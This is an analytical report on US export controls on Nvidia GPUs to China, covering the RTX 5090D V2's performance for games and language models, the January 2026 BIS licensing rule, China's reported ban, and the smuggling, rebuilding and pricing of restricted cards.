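Cutting memory bandwidth by a quarter lowered the frame rate by about 1 per cent on average. The largest gap in Yesky's synthetic graphics tests was 3.4 per cent. Cyberpunk 2077 and Hogwarts Legacy ran with DLSS, which reduces the load on memory by fully rendering fewer pixels, but the other two games ran without it and their frame rates fell no further.

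In a later review, *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, Воробьев (2026) found that the V2 was about 5 per cent slower than the full RTX 5090 at high resolutions and wrote that the restrictions mattered mainly for work with AI models. Since the RTX 5090D falls between these two cards in specification, it is probably within a few per cent of the RTX 5090 in games as well. However, Asia Times cites a Chinese columnist who says that the V2 becomes unstable in 8K games and with large volumes of three-dimensional imagery.

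Games can run with less memory bandwidth partly because the processor has its own fast memory, called a cache. The RTX 5090's cache holds 96 megabytes, so a game can reuse much of the data for a frame without fetching it again from the memory chips. A 14-gigabyte language model is about 150 times the size of that cache, so the card has to read nearly all of the model's weights from the memory chips for every token.

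### What each cut does to text generation

A model with 14 billion weights at 8 bits each occupies 14 gigabytes and fits on all of these cards. For one user, memory bandwidth limits the RTX 5090 to 1,792 ÷ 14 = 128 tokens per second and the V2 to 1,344 ÷ 14 = 96.

The time needed to process the prompt depends on arithmetic throughput instead. A 2,000-token prompt requires about 56 trillion operations with this model. The times in the table are minimums because they assume every card reaches its full dense 8-bit throughput.

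| Card | TPP | Tokens per second, one user | 2,000-token prompt (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 72 | 85 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,708 | 72 | 95 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 128 | 67 |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 128 | 94 |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 96 | 94 |

The throughput cut on the RTX 5090D does not change the speed of text generation, but it adds about 27 milliseconds before the first word of the answer, which a user would hardly notice. The bandwidth cut on the V2 lowers the maximum generation speed by 25 per cent, so a 500-token answer takes at least 5.2 seconds, compared with at least 3.9 seconds on the RTX 5090 or 5090D.

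According to Pabia, EXPreview's review of the V2 found a clear drop in performance in AI and productivity work and almost none in games. That agrees with the calculation, although Pabia gives no figures for the drop. For an operator who serves many users at once, the throughput cut would slow the card more and the bandwidth cut would slow it less, because batching makes speed depend more on arithmetic throughput.

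The smaller memory can matter even more than the lower bandwidth. A model with 28 billion weights at 8 bits each occupies 28 gigabytes. It fits on the RTX 5090D, where it can generate up to 64 tokens per second, but not on the V2. If the V2 held 22 gigabytes of the weights and fetched the other 6 from the computer's main memory over PCIe, at 64 gigabytes per second, the limit would fall to about 9 tokens per second. Compressing the model to 6 bits per weight would instead shrink it to 21 gigabytes and let the V2 run it at up to 64 tokens per second, with some loss of accuracy.

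Even after both cuts, the V2 generates text a third faster than the RTX 4090. Yet exporters must still notify BIS before shipping the RTX 4090 to China, because its TPP is over 4,800, while the published rules exempt the V2.

### China's reported ban on the V2

China was the next government to act against the V2. Its customs authority added the card to a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The newspaper cited a document and two people with knowledge of the matter. Huang was in Beijing that week with President Trump's delegation. Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China* reports that customs told logistics companies and card makers that the V2 would not receive import approval, and that the ban applied only to this model.

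The authorities gave no public reason for the ban. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* reported that customs had published no formal notice and Nvidia had not commented. It connected the decision with Beijing's instructions to large AI companies to stop buying Nvidia processors and use Chinese ones. AI companies that could not get better chips had reportedly been installing the V2 in servers, though neither The Next Web nor Tom's Hardware gives a number. If that was the reason, China restricted the card as an AI product even though the United States exempts it as a gaming product.

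Colorful, a Chinese card maker, disputed the report. At the Computex trade fair in Taipei in June, the company told Mujtaba (2026) that no such decision had been made and that it was still making and selling the card (*Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). Colorful has an interest in reassuring its customers, but both accounts could be true. Customs may have refused permits without a formal decision, and a manufacturer with chips already in China could have kept making cards.

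Colorful's new V2 model at the fair was built for overclocking, which means running a card faster than its official speed. Raising a V2's memory speed by a little over 4 per cent would take its bandwidth past the reported limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. The limit therefore controls the card's official specification more effectively than the performance an owner can get from it.

### What is on sale in late 2026

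Merchants at Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's large electronics market, were still offering an "RTX 5090D" in late October 2026. They quoted about 30,000 yuan for it and more than 50,000 yuan for an RTX 5090, according to Yicai Global's *Prices of High-End Consumer Discrete Graphics Cards at Shenzhen Huaqiangbei Market Rise*. Yicai does not say which version of the 5090D it was, but the V2 is more likely, since deliveries of the original had reportedly stopped a year and a half earlier. The RTX 4090D belongs to an older generation that Nvidia reportedly stopped making in late 2024, so any remaining supply is old stock or used cards.

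New supply of the V2 is uncertain. On 10 October, 快科技's *RTX 5090突然停产！英伟达新旗舰换成RTX 5080 24GB* (2026) cited leakers who said Nvidia would stop making both the RTX 5090 and the V2 and keep their processor for professional cards, which earn it far more. A week later, according to IT之家's *显卡一日一价* (2026), Nvidia senior vice president Jeff Fisher denied that the company had discontinued the RTX 5090 series but admitted that capacity was limited. Another Nvidia executive blamed a shortage of memory. Neither executive is reported to have mentioned the V2 by name.

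Gaming performance alone hardly explains the price gap in Shenzhen between the RTX 5090 and the 5090D V2. The RTX 5090 is about 5 per cent faster at high resolutions, but it cost at least two-thirds more. For AI work, it has 8 more gigabytes of memory, a third more bandwidth and 41 per cent more throughput. One seller told 王 (2026), in *英伟达“停产传闻”掀起涨价潮，实探深圳华强北*, that RTX 5090 buyers now generally wanted it for AI, but another had four or five computers with the card to assemble that day, mostly for gamers. Some of the gap may also be speculation, since these are asking prices in a market full of rumours.

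The RTX 5090 did not cost more in China than elsewhere, even though US rules restrict its export there. 王 was quoted prices of 51,000 to 55,000 yuan (roughly $8,000). *涨疯了！RTX5090发售9个月溢价370%* (青山, 2026) reports that the card had passed $9,000 in the United States by early November, and 快科技 puts the price in Japan at about 51,000 yuan. The worldwide shortage is therefore enough to explain the high price in Shenzhen, and the export controls seem to have added little.

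Gamers who want a card outside the US controls can still buy the RTX 5080, which sold for about 16,000 to 17,000 yuan in late October, roughly double its launch price. The United States has taken no public action against the V2 since its launch. The V2's TPP is still below the limit for gaming cards, and BIS has not added a bandwidth limit to the gaming-card exemption.

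## The January 2026 rule: throughput combined with memory bandwidth

On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first limit on a processor's total memory bandwidth, in a rule that made exports to China easier. Applications to send 3A090 chips to China had faced a presumption of denial. BIS now reviews them case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This change followed President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X, both data-centre chips, as examples, but the RTX 5090 is also far below both limits.

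### What the ceilings decide

The October 2023 thresholds in 3A090 still determine whether a chip needs a licence, and the January ceilings affect only how BIS treats the application. An A100, with a TPP of 4,992, still needs a licence for China, but its exporter now has a chance of getting one.

The bandwidth ceiling therefore doesn't affect chips that stay outside 3A090. If Nvidia doubled the H20's memory bandwidth to 8,000 gigabytes per second without changing its arithmetic throughput, the chip would exceed the ceiling. But its TPP and performance density would still keep it out of 3A090, so the published rules would require no licence. BIS used bandwidth only to decide which applications get a milder review, although the Institute for Progress had wanted it to count in deciding which chips need a licence.

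The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "total DRAM bandwidth" to include all traffic between the processor and its memory chips, whether these are HBM stacks in the same package or GDDR chips on a gaming card. Traffic to memory that the processor reaches over a link to another device counts as either DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so a designer cannot exclude it from the count by moving the memory elsewhere.

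The milder review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from a third country still face a presumption of denial, and so do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. As a result, Baidu has a better chance of receiving H200s in Beijing than a Baidu subsidiary would in Vietnam.

### The H200 and the MI325X

The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but its memory is faster, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's specifications for the MI325X list a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second and about 2,615 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 20,920.

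| Product | TPP | Share of ceiling | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of ceiling | Case-by-case review possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 25% | 1,008 | 16% | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32% | 1,792 | 28% | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,920 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% | Yes |
| B300 | 56,000 | 267% | 8,000 | 123% | No |

BIS calls the eligible chips "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", but the MI325X has 32 per cent more throughput and 25 per cent more memory bandwidth than the H200. Its TPP is so close to the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS probably chose that figure to make it eligible.

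For Nvidia's current data-centre chips, the TPP ceiling is stricter than the bandwidth ceiling. Half of a B300 would have a TPP of 28,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it would easily meet the bandwidth limit but exceed the TPP limit.

Applicants must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in its package, but the rule limits neither. The H200 can exchange about 1,028 gigabytes per second with other devices over NVLink and PCIe combined, well over the limit of 600 in the October 2022 rule.

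### The conditions

To get case-by-case review, an exporter must certify that the sale meets a list of conditions. If the exporter neither supplies the certification nor commits to supplying it before export, BIS applies the presumption of denial.

One condition caps the combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau at half the combined TPP of the units that US customers have received for domestic use since the product went on sale. For a single model, this allows at most one chip for China for every two received by US customers for domestic use. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the initial cap at about 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, a figure from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. IAPS expects the cap to grow by about 150,000 a quarter at first and then level off as American customers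 move to newer chips.

The cap also removes the reason to make a special version for China. A chip with no US buyers has a cap of zero, so a cut-down variant made for China could not qualify if it still exceeded the 3A090 thresholds. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but the regulatory text does not include this date.

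The exporter must also show that US supply is sufficient. Sales to China may not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

The Chinese recipient must also describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers, so that military users and companies on the Entity List cannot use the chips remotely. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The recipient may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

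The last check is a laboratory test in the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It picks a sample from each shipment and confirms that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated. This is stricter than the process for gaming cards such as the RTX 5090D, whose exemption is based on the manufacturer's own figures.

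### What keeps the RTX 5090 out of China

The published rules do not ban the RTX 5090. Its TPP of 6,704 puts it in 3A090.a, but it is a gaming product, so an exporter can notify BIS under License Exception NAC instead of applying for a full licence. The January rule did not change that procedure. The rule's ceilings matter only if the exporter applies for a full licence, most likely after BIS has refused the notification.

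Companies in Asia build most graphics cards, and a shipment from a factory in Taiwan to a distributor in Shenzhen would not count as an export from the United States. To avoid the presumption of denial, the manufacturer would have to send the cards to the United States for testing and then ship them back across the Pacific.

The customer conditions are easier for data centres to meet than for sellers of gaming cards. A cloud company with a locked server room can describe its security and list its users, but a distributor that supplies thousands of gamers through retailers can hardly do so, and the rule includes no guidance on how it should. A Chinese AI company buying RTX 5090s in bulk might therefore qualify more easily than a distributor buying them for gamers, although BIS created NAC to keep trade in gaming cards open.

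The supply condition would also have been hard to meet in late 2026. Nvidia would have had to certify that sending RTX 5090s to China did not delay any American order, and the card was scarce worldwide.

The effect of the private letters of April 2025 on the RTX 5090 can only be inferred. The card exceeds the bandwidth limits reported for Intel's Chinese customers. If Nvidia's letter contains the same limits and covers gaming cards, the RTX 5090 would need a licence, not just a notification. The January rule would not have cancelled that requirement, because a chip can need a licence at 1,400 gigabytes per second and still qualify for case-by-case review below 6,500.

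Nvidia may also have had little interest in trying. In 2025 it could sell the RTX 5090D V2 in China without seeking permission, and by autumn 2026 a shortage meant that buyers elsewhere were paying several times the list price for the full card. BIS does not publish NAC notifications, so outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia submitted one for the RTX 5090. The design of the V2 suggests that the letter was the main obstacle in 2025. A year later, the shortage would be reason enough for Nvidia not to pursue the Chinese market.

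### How much the performance gap shrank

Del Sozzo and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, estimated how far the policy change reduced the gap between the best Nvidia data-centre chip available in the United States and the best one available to countries under the controls. They measured the gap by dividing the first chip's TPP by the second's. Before the change, the best exportable chip was the H20, and the ratio was 56,000 ÷ 2,368, or about 23.6. With the H200, it is 56,000 ÷ 15,832, or 3.54. They found the same gap under the October 2022 rule, because the H800 that Nvidia could sell then had the same TPP as the H200.

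The second figure is based on the December 2025 decision about the H200, not on the ceilings that BIS published in January. The analysis also covers only Nvidia. With AMD's MI325X as the best exportable chip, the gap would be about 2.7.

The result depends heavily on the metric. The B300's TPP is calculated from its throughput in a 4-bit format that the two older chips do not support. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated the ratios for TPP and TPP per dollar, and the table adds ratios for 8-bit throughput and memory bandwidth.

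| B300 compared with | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6 times | 3.54 times |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16 times | 2.57 times |
| Throughput at 8 bits | 15.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 times | 1.7 times |

The H200 is much better for training than the chips Chinese companies could legally buy before, but it is only 20 per cent faster than the H20 at generating text for a single user.

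The comparison covers individual chips, so it leaves out how many China can get. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the H200 only marginally more powerful than Huawei's 910C, but cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity in 2025 was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's. If that is right, the number of H200s matters more to China's total computing power than the performance of each one.

### Can BIS enforce the conditions?

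BIS says the rule change is necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States and that American buyers do not lose factory capacity.

IAPS considers the conditions sensible on paper but largely unenforceable. BIS cannot see chip factories' order books, so it would struggle to disprove an exporter's statement about capacity, which the exporter has a strong incentive to make. Once the chips are in China, BIS cannot switch them off and is unlikely to notice if someone copies a model's weights. Threatening to withhold future chips would not deter a buyer that had already received several hundred thousand.

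This criticism applies much less to the laboratory test and the volume cap. The test takes place before export, and BIS can compare an exporter's sales figures with its accounts and customs records. The rule also says BIS will routinely check the certificates. But most of the promises about Chinese customers concern what happens after delivery, and on those IAPS is more convincing. Its worry about political pressure also has some support. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

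IAPS equates the cap of 900,000 H200s with about two years of Chinese chip production. It cites an Institute for Progress range of 227,400 to 606,400 equivalent chips a year, so the cap could represent about one and a half to four years of production.

The government also takes 25 per cent of the value of the sales through an import tariff, which applies because the chips are made abroad and enter the United States for the laboratory test. IAPS estimates that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies a price of about $30,000 per chip. Because the tariff announcement covers only the H200 and the MI325X, IAPS infers that BIS intends to approve only those two.

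### Approvals and deliveries

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The committee also says that some of Nvidia's requests relied on intermediaries that may have been fronts for smuggling.

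Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China. This was about a quarter of the number requested and close to the initial cap of 900,000 reported by IAPS. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, which account for 31 per cent of the total, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had conducted any serious security review. The January rule excludes military users as defined in the export regulations, and companies on the Pentagon's list do not automatically meet that definition.

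Few of the approved chips had arrived by then. The records carry the label "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

Beijing was a large part of the reason. It had set up its own case-by-case import licences, and the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, those chips were to stay in Hong Kong,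 which lacks the electricity to run them. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so this did not conflict with the American licences.

AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each. At $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October would be about 80,000 chips, or 9 per cent of the number approved. That is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, unless Nvidia recorded most of the sales of those chips elsewhere.

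The ceilings were still in use when Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November. The Commerce Department said that month that it based H200 licensing on the January rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also issued a rule on data centres abroad in November, and neither its summary of that rule nor Morrison Foerster's lists a change to the ceilings. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule. That rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is about 760 H200s or 1,800 RTX 5090s, and BIS reviews applications to exceed it case by case too.

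## Smuggling and resale of gaming cards into China

Exporters must notify the US government before they ship an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 to China, yet traders there sell both cards openly. Journalists have described parts of this trade in detail, including the people who bring the cards in and the workshops that rebuild them for AI work, but nobody has published a count of the cards. The large figures in news reports, such as a $4.6 billion importer or smuggled chips equal to 660,000 H100s, are almost entirely about data-centre hardware.

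### Which parts of the trade are illegal

The phrase "black market" covers sales with very different legal status. Someone who sends an RTX 5090 from California to Shenzhen without notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) breaks US law and is smuggling in the usual sense.

In Taiwan, Britain and many other places, anyone can buy an RTX 4090 without a licence. HotHardware's *Black Market GeForce RTX 4090 GPUs Plucked From Prebuilts Are Going Gangbusters* describes a person in Taiwan who reportedly bought 20 prebuilt PCs for the RTX 4090s inside, to meet demand in China. The purchase was legal, but sending the cards on to China would have required a notification. Data-centre chips have reached China in a similar way. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that DeepSeek obtained Blackwell chips, Nvidia's 2025 generation, through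 countries that permitted their sale.

Owning or selling either card is not an offence in China. Chinese law lets anyone trade the restricted chips as long as they pay the taxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. US rules also cover transfers between two parties in China, but US agents cannot enforce them there. China's reported ban of May 2026 applied to imports, and the only gaming card named in it was the RTX 5090D V2.

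An RTX 4090 on sale in Shenzhen is weak evidence of smuggling. Dealers could import the card freely until 17 November 2023, and those cards can still be resold. The RTX 5090 came out more than a year later, so there is no such legal stock of it. Each one on the mainland arrived under a notification that BIS accepted, arrived in breach of the rules, or came from one of the Chinese factories that assemble the card. BIS does not publish notifications, so outsiders cannot work out what share came by each route.

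### The Gamers Nexus investigation

The fullest account of the trade in individual cards is *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market*, a film by Gamers Nexus, which normally reviews computer parts for gamers. The film came out on 17 August 2025, and an article adapted from it followed that December. According to Gamers Nexus' entry for the Online Journalism Awards, the team spent three weeks in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Huizhou, Zhengzhou, Taipei and Kaohsiung, bought a smuggled GPU, and cut more than 12 hours of interviews into a film of three and a half hours.

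In *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China*, an interview with the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, the outlet's editor, Steve Burke, said he divided the supply chain into roles and looked for one person in each. The first was a user, Vinci Chow of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, whom Reuters had quoted. Chow would not name any suppliers but suggested how to find some. Burke then searched the trading site Alibaba for the names of restricted cards, found them "everywhere", and wrote to the sellers. Two middlemen agreed to talk on camera.

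One of them, Vincent, runs a trading company alone and has no particular interest in GPUs. He asked Burke whether the RTX 5090 was banned. When Burke said it was, Vincent objected that anyone could buy one at the market. Both were partly right, since the published US rules require a notification for the card and Chinese law requires nothing of the buyer. Vincent also thought American export rules did not concern the Chinese government.

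The film also shows a Chinese national in the United States who buys cards from private sellers through classified ads and sends the GPUs to China. Burke considered this person the only interviewee clearly breaking the law.

The largest hardware Burke describes is a group of Grace Blackwell systems, which are data-centre servers. Burke saw them at a testing company in Taiwan and heard that they would go to China after testing. The company did not allow filming, so the film does not show them and this part relies on Burke's account.

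Gamers Nexus established that the smuggling chain exists by interviewing people in nearly every role about their own part in it. Its evidence on the scale of the trade is much weaker. Burke found people by referral, and small traders with little to fear were the most likely to agree to talk. The article puts the market at "billions of dollars a year" but gives no calculation and doesn't separate gaming cards from data-centre chips. Chow, for example, has three or four A100s, which are data-centre chips, according to the interviewer.

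Several interviewees described Nvidia with the Chinese idiom "open one eye, close one eye", meaning that the company ignores the trade. They are outsiders, and their opinion does not show what Nvidia knew. Nvidia had publicly called smuggling a non-starter. According to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, Nvidia told the Financial Times in 2026 that building data centres from smuggled chips was a "dead-end" because it provides no support or repairs for restricted products.

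For single cards, the lack of official repairs matters less than Nvidia suggests. Gamers Nexus visited an independent repair shop that fixes restricted cards along with other cards. Burke says the GPU itself rarely fails. The usual fault is a small part on the circuit board that costs a few cents, and the card goes back into use once the shop replaces it. The shop breaks no Chinese law and takes no part in smuggling, but its repairs slow the decline in the number of restricted cards in China.

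### Workshops that rebuild the cards

Gaming cards are awkward to put in servers because their coolers are often more than three expansion slots thick and blow hot air around inside the case. Chinese workshops solve this by building a thinner card around the same GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes a factory that a forum user visited in late 2023. Workers removed the GPU and memory chips from RTX 4090s and mounted them on a new board with a blower, a fan that pushes air along the card and out of the back. The factory sold the empty boards and old coolers, some for less than $50.

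The only production figure comes from a factory manager who told the Financial Times that the factory had dismantled more than 4,000 GeForce cards in December 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* lists the RTX 4090 as the most popular model. The figure is one person's statement about one month. Many of the cards had probably entered China legally, since December followed a rush to import the RTX 4090 before the notification requirement began.

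The same business later moved on to the RTX 5090. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video of a partly automated factory that transfers the card's GPU and memory to a two-slot board. In June 2025 TechPowerUp found rebuilt 5090s on Goofish, Alibaba's second-hand trading site, and said smaller AI companies and wealthy hobbyists appeared to be buying such cards.

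Export controls do not explain all of this work. Tom's Hardware's *Desperate Chinese factories repurpose last-gen RTX 3090 GPUs into AI accelerators* reports that workshops also rebuilt the RTX 3090, from 2020. That card's total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,270 exempts it from the controls, although the article's headline presents the rebuilding as a way around the US ban. Buyers wanted the RTX 3090 because it was cheaper than the RTX 4090 and has the same 24 gigabytes of memory.

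Some shops also double the RTX 4090's memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes. The card comes with twelve 2-gigabyte memory chips, and the shops use a replacement board with room for twelve more. This does not change TPP, and memory bandwidth stays at about 1,000 gigabytes per second because the additional chips share the existing connections to the processor.

The rebuilt card's extra memory lets an operator run a larger model, or serve more people at once with a smaller one. A model with 70 billion weights at 4 bits each occupies 35 gigabytes, which fits on the rebuilt card but not on the original. The rebuilt card can generate at most 29 tokens per second for one user with this model. A model that takes up 14 gigabytes leaves 10 gigabytes for users' conversations on the original card and 34 on the rebuilt one.

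An RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes of memory and a blower fan is very similar to the L40S, a data-centre card that needs a full licence for export to China. The L40S also has 48 gigabytes, but its memory is slower, at 864 gigabytes per second.

### Why AI companies buy gaming cards

Five smugglers interviewed for The Information's *DeepSeek Spurs Black Market Demand for Nvidia Gaming Chips in China* (2025) said that DeepSeek had increased demand for gaming cards in early 2025. Chinese technology companies had realised that they could run DeepSeek's models on gaming cards for a fraction of what AI chips cost. The smugglers profited from this demand and may have exaggerated it, but their claim is plausible given the hardware.

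A 2024 Chinese order for servers containing 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per GPU. In March 2025, an RTX 5090 cost up to $5,000 on the Chinese black market. For a tenth of the price, the RTX 5090 offered 42 per cent of the H100's 8-bit throughput, 53 per cent of its memory bandwidth and 40 per cent of its memory. The H100 price included the rest of the server, which makes the gaming card look like better value than it was, but the price gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

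The savings are greatest with models that fit on one card. DeepSeek released small models trained on the output of R1, its reasoning model, alongside the full version. One with 32 billion weights occupies 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and an RTX 5090 can run it at up to 112 tokens per second for a single user. The full R1 has 671 billion weights, which at 8 bits each would require 21 RTX 5090s or nine H100s to store. Users' conversations would take additional memory.

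When many cards work together, the lack of fast links becomes a serious handicap. Each RTX 5090 can send only 64 gigabytes per second over PCIe, compared with 450 over an H100's NVLink. Training slows down more than inference because the cards have to combine their corrections to the model after every step.

Buyers of gaming cards also give up high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes per second from its memory, almost three times as much as an RTX 5090. A data centre that uses gaming cards needs more of them for the same output, along with more servers, space and electricity.

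A professor interviewed by Gamers Nexus was relaxed about slower hardware, saying that researchers might have to wait another day or two for a result but would still get it. Burke replied in the ChinaTalk interview that making a job take two days instead of one is roughly what the US government wants. The delay is a nuisance for university research, but it directly raises a company's cost of training a large model.

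### Bulk buyers

Public tenders show some of the larger buyers, but not whether they received what they requested. The biggest plan for gaming cards comes from a company in Urumqi, in western China. Its tender, described in NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips*, lists 12,000 RTX 4090s, more than 8,000 H200s and 4,500 servers with Huawei chips. The gaming cards would provide about a third of the Nvidia hardware's combined TPP. If the company has obtained even half of the RTX 4090s, it has more of them than the factory manager dismantled in December 2023.

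According to AllMind AI's summary of a July 2025 Bloomberg investigation, Chinese investment documents called for more than 115,000 H100s or H200s, mostly in Xinjiang. US officials doubted that such projects could get the chips, and believed that only about 25,000 banned chips were in China at the time.

Universities buy on a much smaller scale. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), in Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 (*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, 2026). The average price was about $30,000, far more than a gaming card costs, so most of the money must have gone on data-centre hardware. In one example, a state-owned telecommunications institute ordered four A100s.

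Gaming cards appear in only one of the listed examples. Shanghai Maritime University sought ten RTX 4090s and two A800s for a project on remotely controlling container terminals, and had not yet awarded the contract. At 20,000 yuan each, a price Chinese shops asked in late 2023, the ten RTX 4090s would cost less than 2 per cent of the total C4ADS counted.

Military procurement records also concern data-centre chips. WireScreen, a business intelligence company, gave The New York Times an analysis of 3,800 records, in which Chinese military units sought Nvidia hardware about 500 times between 2019 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* lists the models as the A100, A800, H100 and H800. An Nvidia spokesperson said these quantities were tiny because advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips. That is a fair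 point about training leading models, but one unit wanted A100 servers to crack passwords, which takes far fewer chips.

### Prices

Prices give a rough idea of how much the controls restrict supply. If a product costs about the same in China as in the United States, Chinese buyers have little trouble getting it. A much higher price in China suggests that the controls, or the risk of breaking them, keep supply below demand.

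The Information reported a price of $5,000 for an RTX 5090 in China in March 2025. That was two and a half times the American list price of $1,999, but HotHardware's *DeepSeek Spurs Crazy Black Market Prices For NVIDIA RTX 50 GPUs* notes that the card was also selling for around $4,000 on eBay in the United States. By autumn 2026 the card was no longer more expensive in China, with asking prices of about $8,000 in Shenzhen and more than $9,000 in America.

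For data-centre hardware the difference is much larger. Four industry sources told Reuters in April 2026 that a server with eight B300 GPUs cost about 7 million yuan in China, up from 4 million in late 2025 (The Next Web, 2026). In June the Financial Times reported a price of more than 8 million. The RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card, is in between. It has the same processor design as the RTX 5090 and three times the memory, and start-ups use it to run language models, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. Its Chinese price rose from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of 2026. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips*, compares this with American prices of up to $13,250.

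| Product | Date | Price in China | Price in the US | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | March 2025 | Up to $5,000 | About $4,000 | 1.25 |
| RTX 5090 | Autumn 2026 | About $8,000 | Over $9,000 | 0.9 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | June 2026 | Up to $20,000 | Up to $13,250 | 1.5 |
| B300 server | April 2026 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
| B300 server | June 2026 | About $1.1 million | About $400,000 | 2.75 |

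The last two rows use different American prices, one from Reuters and one from the Financial Times, so the ratio may not have risen that much in two months. All the figures come from traders or listings, not audited sales. Still, the controls seem to make servers scarce in China while barely affecting the price of a gaming card, which is small, sold in shops around the world and easy for one person to resell.

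The 2026 crackdown may push more AI buyers towards gaming cards. US prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and authorities in Taiwan and Malaysia had opened their own investigations. Even servers with the A100, a chip from 2020, tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan. Several traders told the Financial Times that customers were buying a wider range of Nvidia hardware, including older data-centre equipment and gaming processors modified for AI, but the newspaper gave no figures for the gaming cards.

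### Megaspeed and the shipments through Southeast Asia

On 9 September 2026 C4ADS published a longer report combining its university findings with trade and company records. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. That would cover most of the price of an H100 server, or about 130 RTX 5090s at list price, so the values alone do not show whether the shipments held data-center hardware or gaming cards.

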